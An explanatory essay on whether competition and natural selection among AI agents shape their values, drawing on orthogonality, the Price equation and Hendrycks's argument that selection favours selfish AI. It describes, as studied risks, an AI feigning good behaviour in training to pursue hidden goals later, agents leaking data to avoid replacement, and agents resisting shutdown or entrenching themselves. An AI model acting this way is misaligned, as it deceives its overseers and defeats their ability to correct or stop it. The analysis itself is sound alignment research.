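# Natural selection among AI agents and whether it shapes their values

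## What does it mean to say that reality corrects beliefs but not values?

Natural selection changes a population when some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals. Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence ask whether it also acts on AI agents, software systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Companies copy these agents, alter them and retire the ones that do badly, and the agents may come to compete for money, computing power and users. If agents have different values, and those values affect how often they are copied, competition could change which values are common among AIs.

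That possibility bears on an older argument about what very capable AIs will want. According to that argument, experience corrects an AI's false beliefs, so capable AIs should end up agreeing about the facts. Their values may stay as odd as they were at the start, because nothing comparable corrects them. This report calls the conclusion the arbitrariness claim: becoming more capable does not move an AI's final values towards any particular content. Selection seems to challenge this claim because it is a way for the world to influence values, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that it favours selfishness. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what the original argument shows.

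### Final values and intelligence

A final value, which many writers call a "terminal value" or "terminal goal", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. For example, suppose one AI agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another, equally capable, wants people to flourish. Both may set out to build a steel mill, the first to make wire and the second to make beams for hospitals. The mill is an instrumental goal for both, and either would drop it if it found a better way to achieve its final value.

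The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard case for thinking that both agents could exist. His orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A search for good plans can serve any goal, so a better search gives no reason to expect a different goal. He allows some small exceptions, since a very simple agent may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

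Bostrom argues that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning and still want paperclips. This could be so even if there are moral truths and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, because the agent might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and an agent's planning ability determines how much it can do to the world.

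The thesis is about what is logically possible, as a footnote in the paper makes explicit. It does not cover which combinations of ability and goal engineers will find easy to build or are likely to build. The arbitrariness claim is stronger and needs a further argument, because it concerns what happens to the values of real systems as they improve.

### The argument from reality's feedback

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that reality corrects beliefs but not values. The argument appears in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He says that questions about what the world is like, and how to find out, have close to a single right answer, and that training readily pushes a learner towards it. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes.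 The choice of what to want has no such answer, in his view, because many different sets of values are stable, meaning that an agent holding them would still endorse them after thinking them over.

Suppose both agents believe that a certain steel is stronger than it is. The paperclip agent's wire snaps in the machine, and the other agent's hospital roof sags. Each sees something it predicted would not happen. Each also has its own reason to fix the belief, since the error lost one of them paperclips and the other patients. After enough such failures, they agree on the steel's strength, and in time on physics.

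Now suppose that wanting paperclips is itself a mistake. It is hard to say what the agent could observe that would reveal the mistake. If it predicts that the mill will make a million paperclips and the mill does, then its plan has worked, and the result is good by the only standard the agent applies.

Textbook decision theory makes the asymmetry easy to see. An ideal agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

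EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, P is the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome is, and U is how much it wants that outcome. Evidence *d* changes the agent's confidence in a hypothesis *h* by Bayes' rule, P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) · P(*h*) / P(*d*). U appears nowhere in that rule. Two agents who see the same data, and who did not rule out the truth beforehand, will tend to converge on P however much they differ on U. Real AI systems do not keep their beliefs and their wants in separate tables like this, so the formula shows the shape of the argument and does not prove it for any actual machine.

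Reflection does not correct an agent's values either, because the agent judges any change to its final values by the values it has now. The paperclip agent can foresee that if it came to care about people there would be fewer paperclips, which counts against the change. Bostrom lists exceptions. For instance, other parties may refuse to deal with an agent whose goals they distrust, so the agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify that it had done so. In that case the agent's circumstances do lead it to change its values, but only because the change serves its old values.

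Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, makes the same point with the image of an "attractor well". Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so learners converge on similar ways of reasoning, as balls roll to the bottom of a bowl. This convergence does not determine what the system optimises for, and Soares sees no similarly strong pull that would draw an AI's aims towards the ones its makers prefer.

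Both men offer human history as evidence. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for reproductive success, and when their descendants became able to reason about almost anything, they went to the Moon and invented contraception. Their abilities carried over to the new circumstances far better than any attachment to reproduction did. This is a single case, and its relevance is disputed. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, thinks evolution differs too much from the likely training of advanced AI for us to draw detailed lessons from it. Still, his may be the clearest short statement of the asymmetry. He says the universe provides endless tests of whether a statement is true or a plan works, but no matching test of whether an outcome is good.

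### Training is part of reality too

An AI's training signal is also part of reality, however, and it can penalise a preference. If the developers ask the paperclip agent to run a clinic during training, and it spends the clinic's budget on wire, it gets a low score. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numerical weights to improve its score, then weakens whatever in the network led to that choice. Developers can do this as often as they like and on any subject.

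There is evidence that such pressure also affects behaviour in cases it isn't applied to. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took an otherwise ordinary training run and added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests for deception and for cheating on the scoring, the resulting model beat a baseline trained with the same amount of computing. When these conversations dealt only with health, the model's behaviour improved on other subjects as well. It also became harder to talk into harmful behaviour.

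Byrnes reports a related argument from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, two researchers on the optimistic side. They argue that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to bring it about, so people can teach an AI preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes's example is that he firmly believes nobody should make a super-plague, although he has no idea how to make one.

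The usual reply is that training rewards behaviour, and many different values produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky's claim already allowed for this, since it says that a system escapes correction if it fits the training signal on the cases tested and departs from it elsewhere. Suppose the paperclip agent works out that its developers will retrain it if it buys wire, so it runs the clinic impeccably while planning to return to paperclips once it has more freedom. It scores the same as the agent that cares about the patients, so gradient descent has no difference in score to act on.

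*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes three different kinds of motivation that would do equally well in a simple model of training. One AI wants the reward itself, or something close to it. Another has an almost arbitrary long-term goal and behaves well so that its developers will deploy it. A third has a patchwork of narrow habits that happen to fit the training tasks. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that AIs that act identically in training may act in radically different ways afterwards.

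A small experiment shows that training two models on the same behaviour can leave them with different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same language model read documents explaining a set of cheese preferences. One copy read that the reason was that affordable things are better, and the other that it was a liking for things American. Both copies then trained on identical conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second leaned towards pro-American positions on political questions. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the general point that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so diverge on new cases.

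But the experimenters in the cheese study did choose the models' values, using documents instead of rewards. Li and colleagues used the same method on a more serious problem, AI agents that take harmful actions, such as leaking company data, when they learn that they may be replaced. Together with ordinary fine-tuning, it cut the rate of such behaviour in one model from 68% to 5%. Developers who cannot set a model's values by scoring its behaviour may therefore have other ways to do so. The benchmarks in the OpenAI result also measure behaviour, so the result leaves open whether the model cares about honesty or has learned what graders in general reward. It is still evidence against the idea that each correction changes only one habit.

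The claim that reality does not correct values is too broad, since a training signal can correct them as long as the difference between good and bad values shows up in the behaviour it scores. But while people can test beliefs about steel wherever there is steel, they can test whether an AI cares about people only where somebody has built a test for it, and the builders can get it wrong. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that an AI can also earn a high score by deceiving them.

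### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call an AI's values arbitrary may mean any of three things. They may mean that **intelligence does not fix the values**, so you cannot infer what an agent wants from how able it is. This is the orthogonality thesis, and refuting it would require showing that ability itself changes values, perhaps through some moral insight that no good planner could miss. Selection cannot show that, because even if every agent that wants paperclips disappears when nobody will pay for its services, it was still possible for an intelligent agent to want them.

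They may mean instead that **nobody can predict the values in advance**. Bostrom denies that this follows from his thesis, and he gives several ways to predict them. One can ask what the designers intend and whether they are able to achieve it. If a digital mind is a copy of a human one, it may inherit that person's motives. Some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, are useful for nearly any final value, a pattern called instrumental convergence. Selection has more to offer on this meaning than on the others, because it would add another method of prediction. Anyone who knew which values lead to more copies could forecast which ones will be common.

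The remaining possibility is that the values **have no connection with what is good**. A value can be perfectly predictable and still worthless. If some market reliably multiplied agents that make paperclips, observers could confidently forecast a world full of paperclips, but the forecast would not make people any better off. Answering this concern requires showing that what gets an AI copied is also worth wanting, which depends on ethics and on who or what does the copying. Each of the three possibilities therefore needs its own answer.

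### Correcting an agent and filtering a population

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population evolves by natural selection while three things hold:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their form, workings or behaviour.
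- **Differential fitness:** the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Retention:** offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. Biologists call this heritability.

Lewontin's conditions require neither genes nor a struggle over scarce resources. He notes that cultural inheritance would also work, and that the principles apply to any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. Selection among AI agents therefore requires only that agents differ, that successors resemble their predecessors (by inheriting weights or instructions, for example), and that some kinds are copied or kept more than others. A kind's fitness is its rate of copying, whatever causes it.

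One of Lewontin's examples shows that selection can happen among molecules that learn nothing about their environment. In experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, an enzyme copied strands of RNA in a test tube. When a chemical that interferes with copying was present, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If the two start in equal numbers with ample raw material, then after an hour the mutant has doubled 30 times and the original between 14 and 15 times, so the mutant outnumbers the original by about 42,000 to one. Without the chemical, both double every minute and their proportions don't change.

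Selection is a different process from the one that taught the two agents about steel. In *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, an essay from the 1980s, Levins and Lewontin distinguish theories in which the individual members of a group change from theories in which sorting changes the group's make-up. An agent that revises a belief about steel has itself changed. Under selection, the paperclip agent may go on wanting paperclips just as strongly until its owner switches it off. If firms meanwhile make a thousand copies of the agent that cares about people, the population's average values change a great deal even though no individual agent's values have changed.

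Philosophers of biology disagree about how much selection can explain. According to Helgeson's (2013) summary in *What selection can and cannot explain*, Elliott Sober argued that selection cannot explain why an individual organism has the traits it does rather than different ones. *The negative view of natural selection* (Birch, 2012) replies that this argument relies on a faulty test of what counts as an explanation. The case of AI need not depend on settling this dispute, because even on Sober's view selection can explain why one kind of agent is common and another rare.

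It matters that an AI company both trains models and selects among them. Gradient descent alters a particular network, and the company then compares several finished models, releases one and discards the others. An agent that wants paperclips but behaves perfectly in training may keep that value through gradient descent. Whether it survives selection depends on whether wanting paperclips ever affects anything that the company, its customers or its competitors respond to.

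## How can selection change the values in a population?

Suppose that a larger share of the AI agents in some industry seek power than a year ago, meaning that they try to gain money, computing power or authority beyond what their tasks need. Firms may have copied the power-seeking agents more often than the others. Alternatively, firms may have copied all the agents at the same rate, while a new round of training made some agents' successors more power-seeking than the agents they replaced. In 1970, the evolutionary theorist George Price published an equation that separates these two causes.

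### The Price equation

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, writes the equation as

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

- *z* is how much of the trait one agent has. If agents either have the trait or lack it, *z* is 1 or 0.
- *w* is the agent's fitness, here the number of successors it leaves.
- A bar means an average over the population, so w̄ is average fitness and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next.
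- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. This is the **selection term**.
- Δ*z*, without a bar, is the difference between an agent and its own successors. E(*w* Δ*z*) is the average of that difference, with more weight on agents that leave more successors. This is the **transmission term**.

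For AI, the transmission term covers everything that makes a successor differ from its predecessor, including fine-tuning, a rewritten prompt or a complete redesign. If a firm copies a model's weights and instructions exactly, Δ*z* is zero. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that the equation requires only some similarity between one version and the next. A model trained from scratch can therefore count as a successor if its developers reuse the earlier model's data and methods.

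For example, suppose 20 of 100 agents seek power and leave 1.1 successors each on average, while the other 80 leave 1.0 each. If copying is exact, the next generation has 22 power-seeking agents out of 102, so their share rises from 20% to about 21.6%. The Price equation gives the same answer. For a trait that agents either have or lack, the covariance is the difference in fitness times the trait's variance, which is 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.016. The transmission term is zero because copying is exact. Dividing 0.016 by the average fitness of 1.02 gives a rise of about 1.6 percentage points.

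How much a trait spreads in a generation depends on its variance in the population as well as its fitness advantage. With the same advantage, a trait shared by half the agents gains about 2.4 percentage points, while one shared by 1% gains only 0.1.

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its symbols, so it describes a past change and does not predict the next one. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. He thinks the equation is mainly useful for defining selection in any population. Predicting next year's AI agents also requires knowing how many successors each kind will leave and how retraining will change them.

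A trait can have a positive covariance with success without causing it. If the best coding model on the market also happens to seek power, power-seeking will spread with it, even if customers care only about the code. Hendrycks, following Godfrey-Smith, therefore adds the condition that natural selection acts on a trait only if the trait itself helps cause the extra copies.

Fitness may also depend on a measurement that misses what people care about. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated models whose beliefs each had a test score and a separate true value to the world. Only the scores determined which models left successors. In one set of runs, a tenth of the starting beliefs came from a cluster of high-scoring, mostly harmful beliefs. By the end, about 32% of the beliefs in the population were both harmful and high-scoring.

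### When retraining cancels selection

Suppose developers retrain each new generation and remove the trait from some of the power-seeking agents. In the example, selection has produced 22 such agents out of 102. To bring the share back to 20%, the developers must reduce that number to 20.4 by removing the trait from about 7.3% of them. The transmission term is then −0.016 and exactly offsets the selection term.

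If developers correct fewer power-seeking agents, the trait spreads, but it need not take over. At a correction rate of 5% per generation, it settles at 45% of the population, because developers have more carriers to correct as its share grows. Biologists call this mutation-selection balance. In Frank's simplest case, the less fit type settles at a share of μ/*s*, where μ is the rate at which mutation produces it and *s* is its disadvantage. Here the less fit type is the agents that do not seek power, and retraining is the mutation that keeps producing them. Their disadvantage is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1%, so a 5% correction rate keeps them at 5/9.1, or about 55%, of the population.

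If correction removes the trait from more than about 9.1% of successors, the trait dies out even though it is fitter. Each carrier leaves 1.1 successors on average, but fewer than 1.0 of them still have the trait after correction.

This threshold assumes that retraining never creates new carriers. If developers correct 10% of power-seeking agents but accidentally make 1% of the others power-seeking, perhaps by rewarding profit too crudely, the trait settles at about 23% of the population instead of disappearing. The correction rate must also count only agents that actually lose the trait, because an agent that has learned to hide its power-seeking from the developers is still a carrier.

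Because retraining can have such a strong effect, a trend in AI behaviour is poor evidence about what competition rewards. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, makes the same point about songs, using simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations in which each new singer learns from five older ones. In the first simulation, selection favours simplicity. Learners prefer teachers with simple songs, and their copies are, on average, equally simple. In the second, there is no selection. Learners pick teachers at random, but they forget details, so the songs become simpler. In the third, selection favours complexity. Learners prefer teachers with elaborate songs, but they forget so much that the songs become simpler anyway. Average complexity falls in almost the same way in all three simulations.

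Nettle argues that genes rarely behave like this, because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA encodes, while people reshape what they learn to suit their own purposes. AI involves both kinds of copying, since computers copy weights more accurately than cells copy DNA, and developers then deliberately change the weights. So AI agents could become more honest over a decade even if customers preferred flatterers throughout, because developers were training flattery out faster than customers selected for it. In that case, honesty would start to decline once the developers stopped.

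### How fast selection works

Suppose one variant multiplies by 1.10 each generation and its rival by 1.05. The ratio of the first variant to the second then grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, per generation. If the fitter variant starts at 1% of the population, the ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 1:1, and this takes

ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99 generations.

The variant stays rare for much of that time, making up only about 9% of the population after 49 generations. Starting from one in a million would take about 297 generations, three times as long, because the time depends on the logarithm of the variant's initial rarity. Halving the growth advantage roughly doubles the time.

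How many years this takes depends on what counts as a generation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment, which they estimate takes three months to a year. By that measure, the 99 generations would last between 25 and 99 years. In their simulated examples, once people stopped controlling which AIs were copied, populations took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to the mix of behaviour that selection favoured. Lo and Zhao chose the parameters for illustration, not as forecasts, but the results show that a population can look well behaved for a long time while selection slowly changes it.

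Hendrycks argues that once AIs can edit their own code, several generations could fit into a few minutes and millions or billions into a human lifetime. But fast copying does not by itself produce a new generation in the evolutionary sense. A company can start a million instances of a model in an hour, but if they all have the same weights and instructions, selection has no differences to act on.

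The outcome also depends on how often agents are copied compared with how often they are retrained. In the earlier example, developers retrained after every round of copying and needed to correct about 9.1% of carriers to drive the trait out. If ten rounds of copying happen between retrainings, the power-seeking agents gain by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and developers must correct more than 61% of them each time. The fast generations Hendrycks describes would therefore be dangerous mainly if human correction stayed slow.

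Agents can also change by learning. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), models a population whose environment has just changed, so that only a few members behave in the way that now brings the most growth. With selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if those members are rare enough, and it never happens if there are none. If the other agents can learn and pass on what they have learned, and this closes a tenth of their remaining distance from that behaviour in each generation, more than half of the distance is gone after seven generations, however few agents had the behaviour at the start. Selection then loses most of its influence because the agents have become alike.

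That model assumes that learning moves agents towards the behaviour that multiplies fastest, whereas real developers train towards whatever target they set. The paper also considers agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the one an evaluator rates best. If the evaluator has the wrong target, agents that generate more variants reach the wrong behaviour sooner, and selection on real outcomes may be slow to correct it. As long as developers retrain heavily, their choice of target will probably affect AI values more than differences in copying do.

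### Luck when there are few lineages

A firm may go bankrupt over a lawsuit unrelated to its models, and the models' values disappear with the firm. Such accidents cause random drift. If *w* in the Price equation is the number of successors that agents actually leave, the selection term includes the effects of these accidents. Gardner explains that to exclude luck from the term, fitness must be defined as the expected number of successors.

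To see when luck matters most, take a variant with *n* carriers in a population of constant size *N* and a fitness advantage *s*. *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment* gives its chance of eventually taking over the whole population as

Π = (1 − e^(−*sn*)) / (1 − e^(−*sN*)).

If one of five lineages seeks power and has a 10% advantage, its chance of taking over is about 24%, compared with 20%, its initial share, if it had no advantage. If 200 of 1,000 lineages sought power with the same advantage, power-seeking would almost certainly take over. The older formula in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* has an extra factor of two in its exponents and gives the single lineage a 29% chance, which is still not far from the 20% expected by luck alone.

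As a rule of thumb, random drift outweighs selection when a lineage's reproductive advantage (*s*) times the number of lineages (*N*) is well below one. With five lineages and a 2% advantage, the product is 0.1, and the advantage raises a lineage's chance of taking over the population only from 20% to about 21%.

*N* should be the number of lineages that rise and fall independently, which can be far smaller than the number of models. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, but according to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), most of them derive from a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. The number of instances is an even worse estimate of *N*, because a million copies of one model can all stop at once if its developer withdraws it. *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive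 giant genotype frequency fluctuations* analyses populations in which whole types rise and fall independently of each other, and finds that these fluctuations can hide much larger differences in fitness than ordinary drift does.

If only a handful of frontier lineages exist, small differences in the fitness of their values will have little influence on which values win. Accidents and whatever values the developers happened to instil will matter more. This supports the arbitrariness claim, since it makes values harder to predict from fitness. Large differences will still matter, because a model that most customers refuse to use will soon disappear even if it has only four rivals. The formulas are only a rough guide, since they assume many small random events, and a few firms making large decisions may behave quite differently.

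Hendrycks thinks selection on AI will be strong. He says that anyone who expects it to be weak has to argue that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents, and that those agents will not compete much. The first two claims are plausible for frontier lineages retrained once or twice a year, but competition between their developers is harder to dismiss.

Chance also operates inside a single lineage when developers train a new model on the output of an old one. Each model then learns from a finite sample of its parent's output, which may not include rare behaviour. Gilestro shows that in a simple version of this process, diversity declines exactly as it does under genetic drift. In one experiment, a small image-generating network retrained on its own output went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. When about 10% of the training data was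 real images, the network kept producing all thirty.

In Gilestro's model, whether a rare behaviour survives depends on the number of real examples in each generation, not their share of the training data. If a behaviour appears once in ten thousand examples, each generation needs about ten thousand fresh real examples to have even a 63% chance of including it. A scruple that an agent seldom needs to show, such as refusing to help with a rare kind of fraud, could therefore disappear from a lineage even though nothing selected against it.

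### Instances, prompts, lineages and firms

Selection can act at once on running instances of a model, prompts and memories, model lineages, and the firms that own them. An operator may keep some instances and shut down others, but this changes the population's values only if the instances differ in their prompts or memories. Prompts and memories are easy to vary and copy, so a business might try hundreds of versions in a week and keep those that bring in the most sales. Model lineages are fewer and change more slowly. Firms can last for decades, and when one fails, its training methods may be lost.

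Selection at these levels can have opposite effects. For example, two firms might each have 100 agents, with 50 power-seeking agents in the first and 10 in the second, so the overall share is 30%. Managers in both firms copy power-seeking agents 1.1 times as often as the others, but customers prefer the second firm, which grows to 150 agents while the first stays at 100. After one round, the share of power-seeking agents has risen to 52% in the first firm and 11% in the second, but fallen to 27.5% across both. Gardner explains that the covariance in the Price equation splits into a part between groups and a part within them, and in this example the part between groups is larger.

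The result depends on how often selection happens within groups and how often it happens between them. Frank treats selection within a group as part of the group's transmission term, because it changes what the group passes on. If there is a limit to how large groups can grow, selection within groups dominates more as more rounds of it occur for each round between groups. In his example, shortened mitochondrial genomes in yeast copy themselves faster than complete ones, so they can spread through a cell even though they make the cell less likely to reproduce.

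Firms may revise prompts every week, while customers might take months to switch suppliers. If the managers in the example go through ten rounds of copying before the customers' preference takes effect, power-seeking agents come to make up 72% of the first firm and 22% of the second. The second firm still grows to 150 agents and the first stays the same size, but the overall share of power-seeking agents rises from 30% to 42%.

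## Why might selection favour selfish AI agents?

The example of the two firms simply assumed that managers copied power-seeking agents more often than the others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks real competition would have much the same effect. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may manage to build unselfish agents, but he expects those agents to lose to selfish ones.

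In lecture slides, Hendrycks makes the bolder claim that natural selection "will dominate" in determining which AIs become the most influential. The cautious version is easier to defend but still controversial.

### Butler's letter and artificial life

In 1863, four years after Darwin published his theory of evolution, the English novelist Samuel Butler applied it to machines. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he predicted that machines would replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth. Among machines, he wrote, "subservience to the use of man" had played the role that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He expected these machines to be free of greed and ambition. They would treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build their offspring. But he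 thought this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. The letter ends, perhaps not quite seriously, with a call to destroy every machine.

Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that organisms designed by people would reproduce and evolve within fifty to a hundred years. They expected this evolution to be extremely fast, since the organisms would have some conscious control over their own reproduction and could pass on what they had acquired. The closest thing at the time was the computer virus, and they noted that it evolved mainly because programmers rewrote it. They urged people to start shaping artificial life before it arrived. In both accounts a great deal depends on who controls reproduction, and Hendrycks and his critics disagree about the same issue.

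### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps spread an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. A lion's information is its genes, and an AI's could be its weights, code or instructions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A lion doesn't need to know this or wish the cubs harm for its behaviour to count as selfish. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon become rare.

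An AI that takes over a task and leaves people without work has behaved selfishly in Hendrycks's sense, even if it has no idea what a human is. The same is true of a chatbot whose pleas not to be turned off lead users to protect it, whether or not it feels anything. He also considers an AI selfish if it helps build a system so complicated that only AIs can run it.

Under this definition, Hendrycks doesn't have to show that AIs will develop malicious desires, but his first premise is also less alarming than it sounds. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that one could describe cocker spaniels' genes as cleverly manipulating breeders with floppy ears and soft fur. That description isn't strictly wrong, but we can't learn anything about the dog's temperament from it. An AI that spreads because it does its job well is like the spaniel. Everything that selection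 favours is good at spreading, so Hendrycks has to show that selection favours ways of spreading that harm people.

Hendrycks also distinguishes selfishness from seeking power and from self-preservation. These may help an agent spread, but they can also hinder it. An agent that hoards resources may lose to one that uses them to make other agents. An agent may also do better to make varied successors than exact copies, in case a rival finds a weakness that all the copies share. It may even sacrifice itself for its relatives. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but she is protecting relatives that carry the same genes, so Hendrycks calls her a selfish carrier of information.

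By this reasoning, a lineage of AI agents could be selfish even if every agent in it lets its owner shut it down. If better versions replace old ones, the lineage may spread faster than a rival whose agents resist being replaced. Hendrycks also doubts that an AI obsessed with paperclips would do well against competitors without such an obsession. He worries about agents that act as if their goal were to spread, which may not be the agents that seize the most power.

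### How competition between firms selects agents

Hendrycks illustrates the process with a story he calls speculative. Companies give AI agents goals, such as designing a car or planning a marketing campaign, and constraints on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught, or to break the law when the profit exceeds the fine. The less careful company's agent therefore has every option the other agent has, plus some illegal ones.

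For example, suppose two agents each earn $100,000 a month legally, and once a month each can make another $10,000 by breaking a regulation. If the fine is $100,000 and regulators notice 5% of violations, the expected fine is $5,000. The agent with the weaker constraint breaks the regulation and earns $105,000 on average. If regulators notice 15% of violations, the expected fine is $15,000, so that agent obeys the regulation and earns the same as its rival. If it judges the odds correctly, it never earns less than its rival on average.

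That changes if other people respond to the constraint. If customers can tell which agent will never break the law, and will pay 6% more for it, that agent earns $106,000 and gains the advantage. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where nobody can check which constraints an agent really follows.

Competition between companies can select for dishonest agents even if no manager wants one. Managers run more copies of the agent that brings in more money. Rival companies imitate its design, and those that refuse lose customers. Because agents' dispositions affect profit, this competition changes which dispositions are common.

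Over time the agents also get more freedom. At first, employees check an agent's work carefully. After months without a mistake, checking looks like a waste of money, and the company stops doing it. Employees then replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as to create a new campaign based on past successes. For these, an agent may need access to bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire people. Hendrycks thinks armies would face the same pressure. If commanders are sure to lose a war without autonomous weapons, they may accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

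Selection also favours agents that are hard to remove. An agent that is part of a company's payroll, accounts and customer service is more likely to be running in five years than one the company can switch off in a minute. Hendrycks expects some agents to encourage this dependence, for instance by persuading their owners that an off switch makes the agents less reliable.

In the last stage of Hendrycks's scenario, AIs develop other AIs. The ones with the fewest constraints improve fastest and drift furthest from what their designers intended. In the extreme case, which Hendrycks calls fitness convergence, AIs that can edit their own values drop every value except spreading, because any other value would leave them with fewer copies. At that point people no longer have much influence over what the next generation of AIs is like.

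### Does competition make technology less safe?

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could read the rules that IBM's Deep Blue used to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers later turned to neural networks, which performed better but were much harder to inspect. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they will select for selfishness, because Deep Blue had no concern for others that developers could have given up.

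Other technologies have become safer under competition. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which advertise their safety and suffer when they neglect it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had predicted that competition between suppliers would lower its standards.

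Hendrycks also mentions aviation, where deaths on US commercial flights fell by 95% in twenty years. He credits regulation and wants something similar for AI. So he and his critics agree that a competitive industry can become safer if unsafe companies bear the consequences of their failures, but they disagree about whether AI companies will bear them.

Aviation may be an easy case, because the passengers who choose an airline also die if it crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe one. Someone who hires a ruthless AI negotiator, however, keeps the gains while others bear the losses. Boudry and Friederich also admit that AI will be harder to regulate. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI can fail in countless ways and its own engineers don't fully understand it. Boudry and Friederich reply that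 this might make AI dangerous without making it selfish. These are different problems, but companies that can't see how an agent gets its results may also fail to notice that they are rewarding selfish methods.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had left out the people who choose the AIs. In his 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he also asks why Hendrycks relies on verbal arguments when biology and economics have many formal models. He finds this especially odd in someone who puts the probability of doom above 80%.

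Cowen thinks any model of selection among AI agents should include the fact that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, for instance. He doubts that most people want a ruthless AI, though some may, and says he doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires research assistants.

The other is that people can give AIs incentives, as employers do with staff. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) whose effort it can't fully observe. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the textbook solution is to charge it a fixed fee and let it keep whatever it earns beyond that. It then gains or loses the full value of its effort, so it has no reason to shirk. Cowen says people might achieve this ideal result with AIs that don't mind risk. If AIs dislike risk, they will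 shirk somewhat, and if they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them, which is itself a form of selection.

The conditions for natural selection do not determine which traits it favours. Hendrycks leaves this out when he writes that once the conditions hold, the only remaining question is how intense the pressure will be. If customers prefer considerate agents, for example, stronger competition makes considerate agents spread faster.

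Hendrycks's partial answer is that people select what appears useful to them. An AI can win approval by telling people what they already believe. Companies copied TikTok's short clips because the clips held people's attention, whether or not they did people any good. An AI can also please its user by harming someone else, and a contract between the AI and its user gives neither a reason to care about that harm. Paying the AI a share of the profits may make this problem worse.

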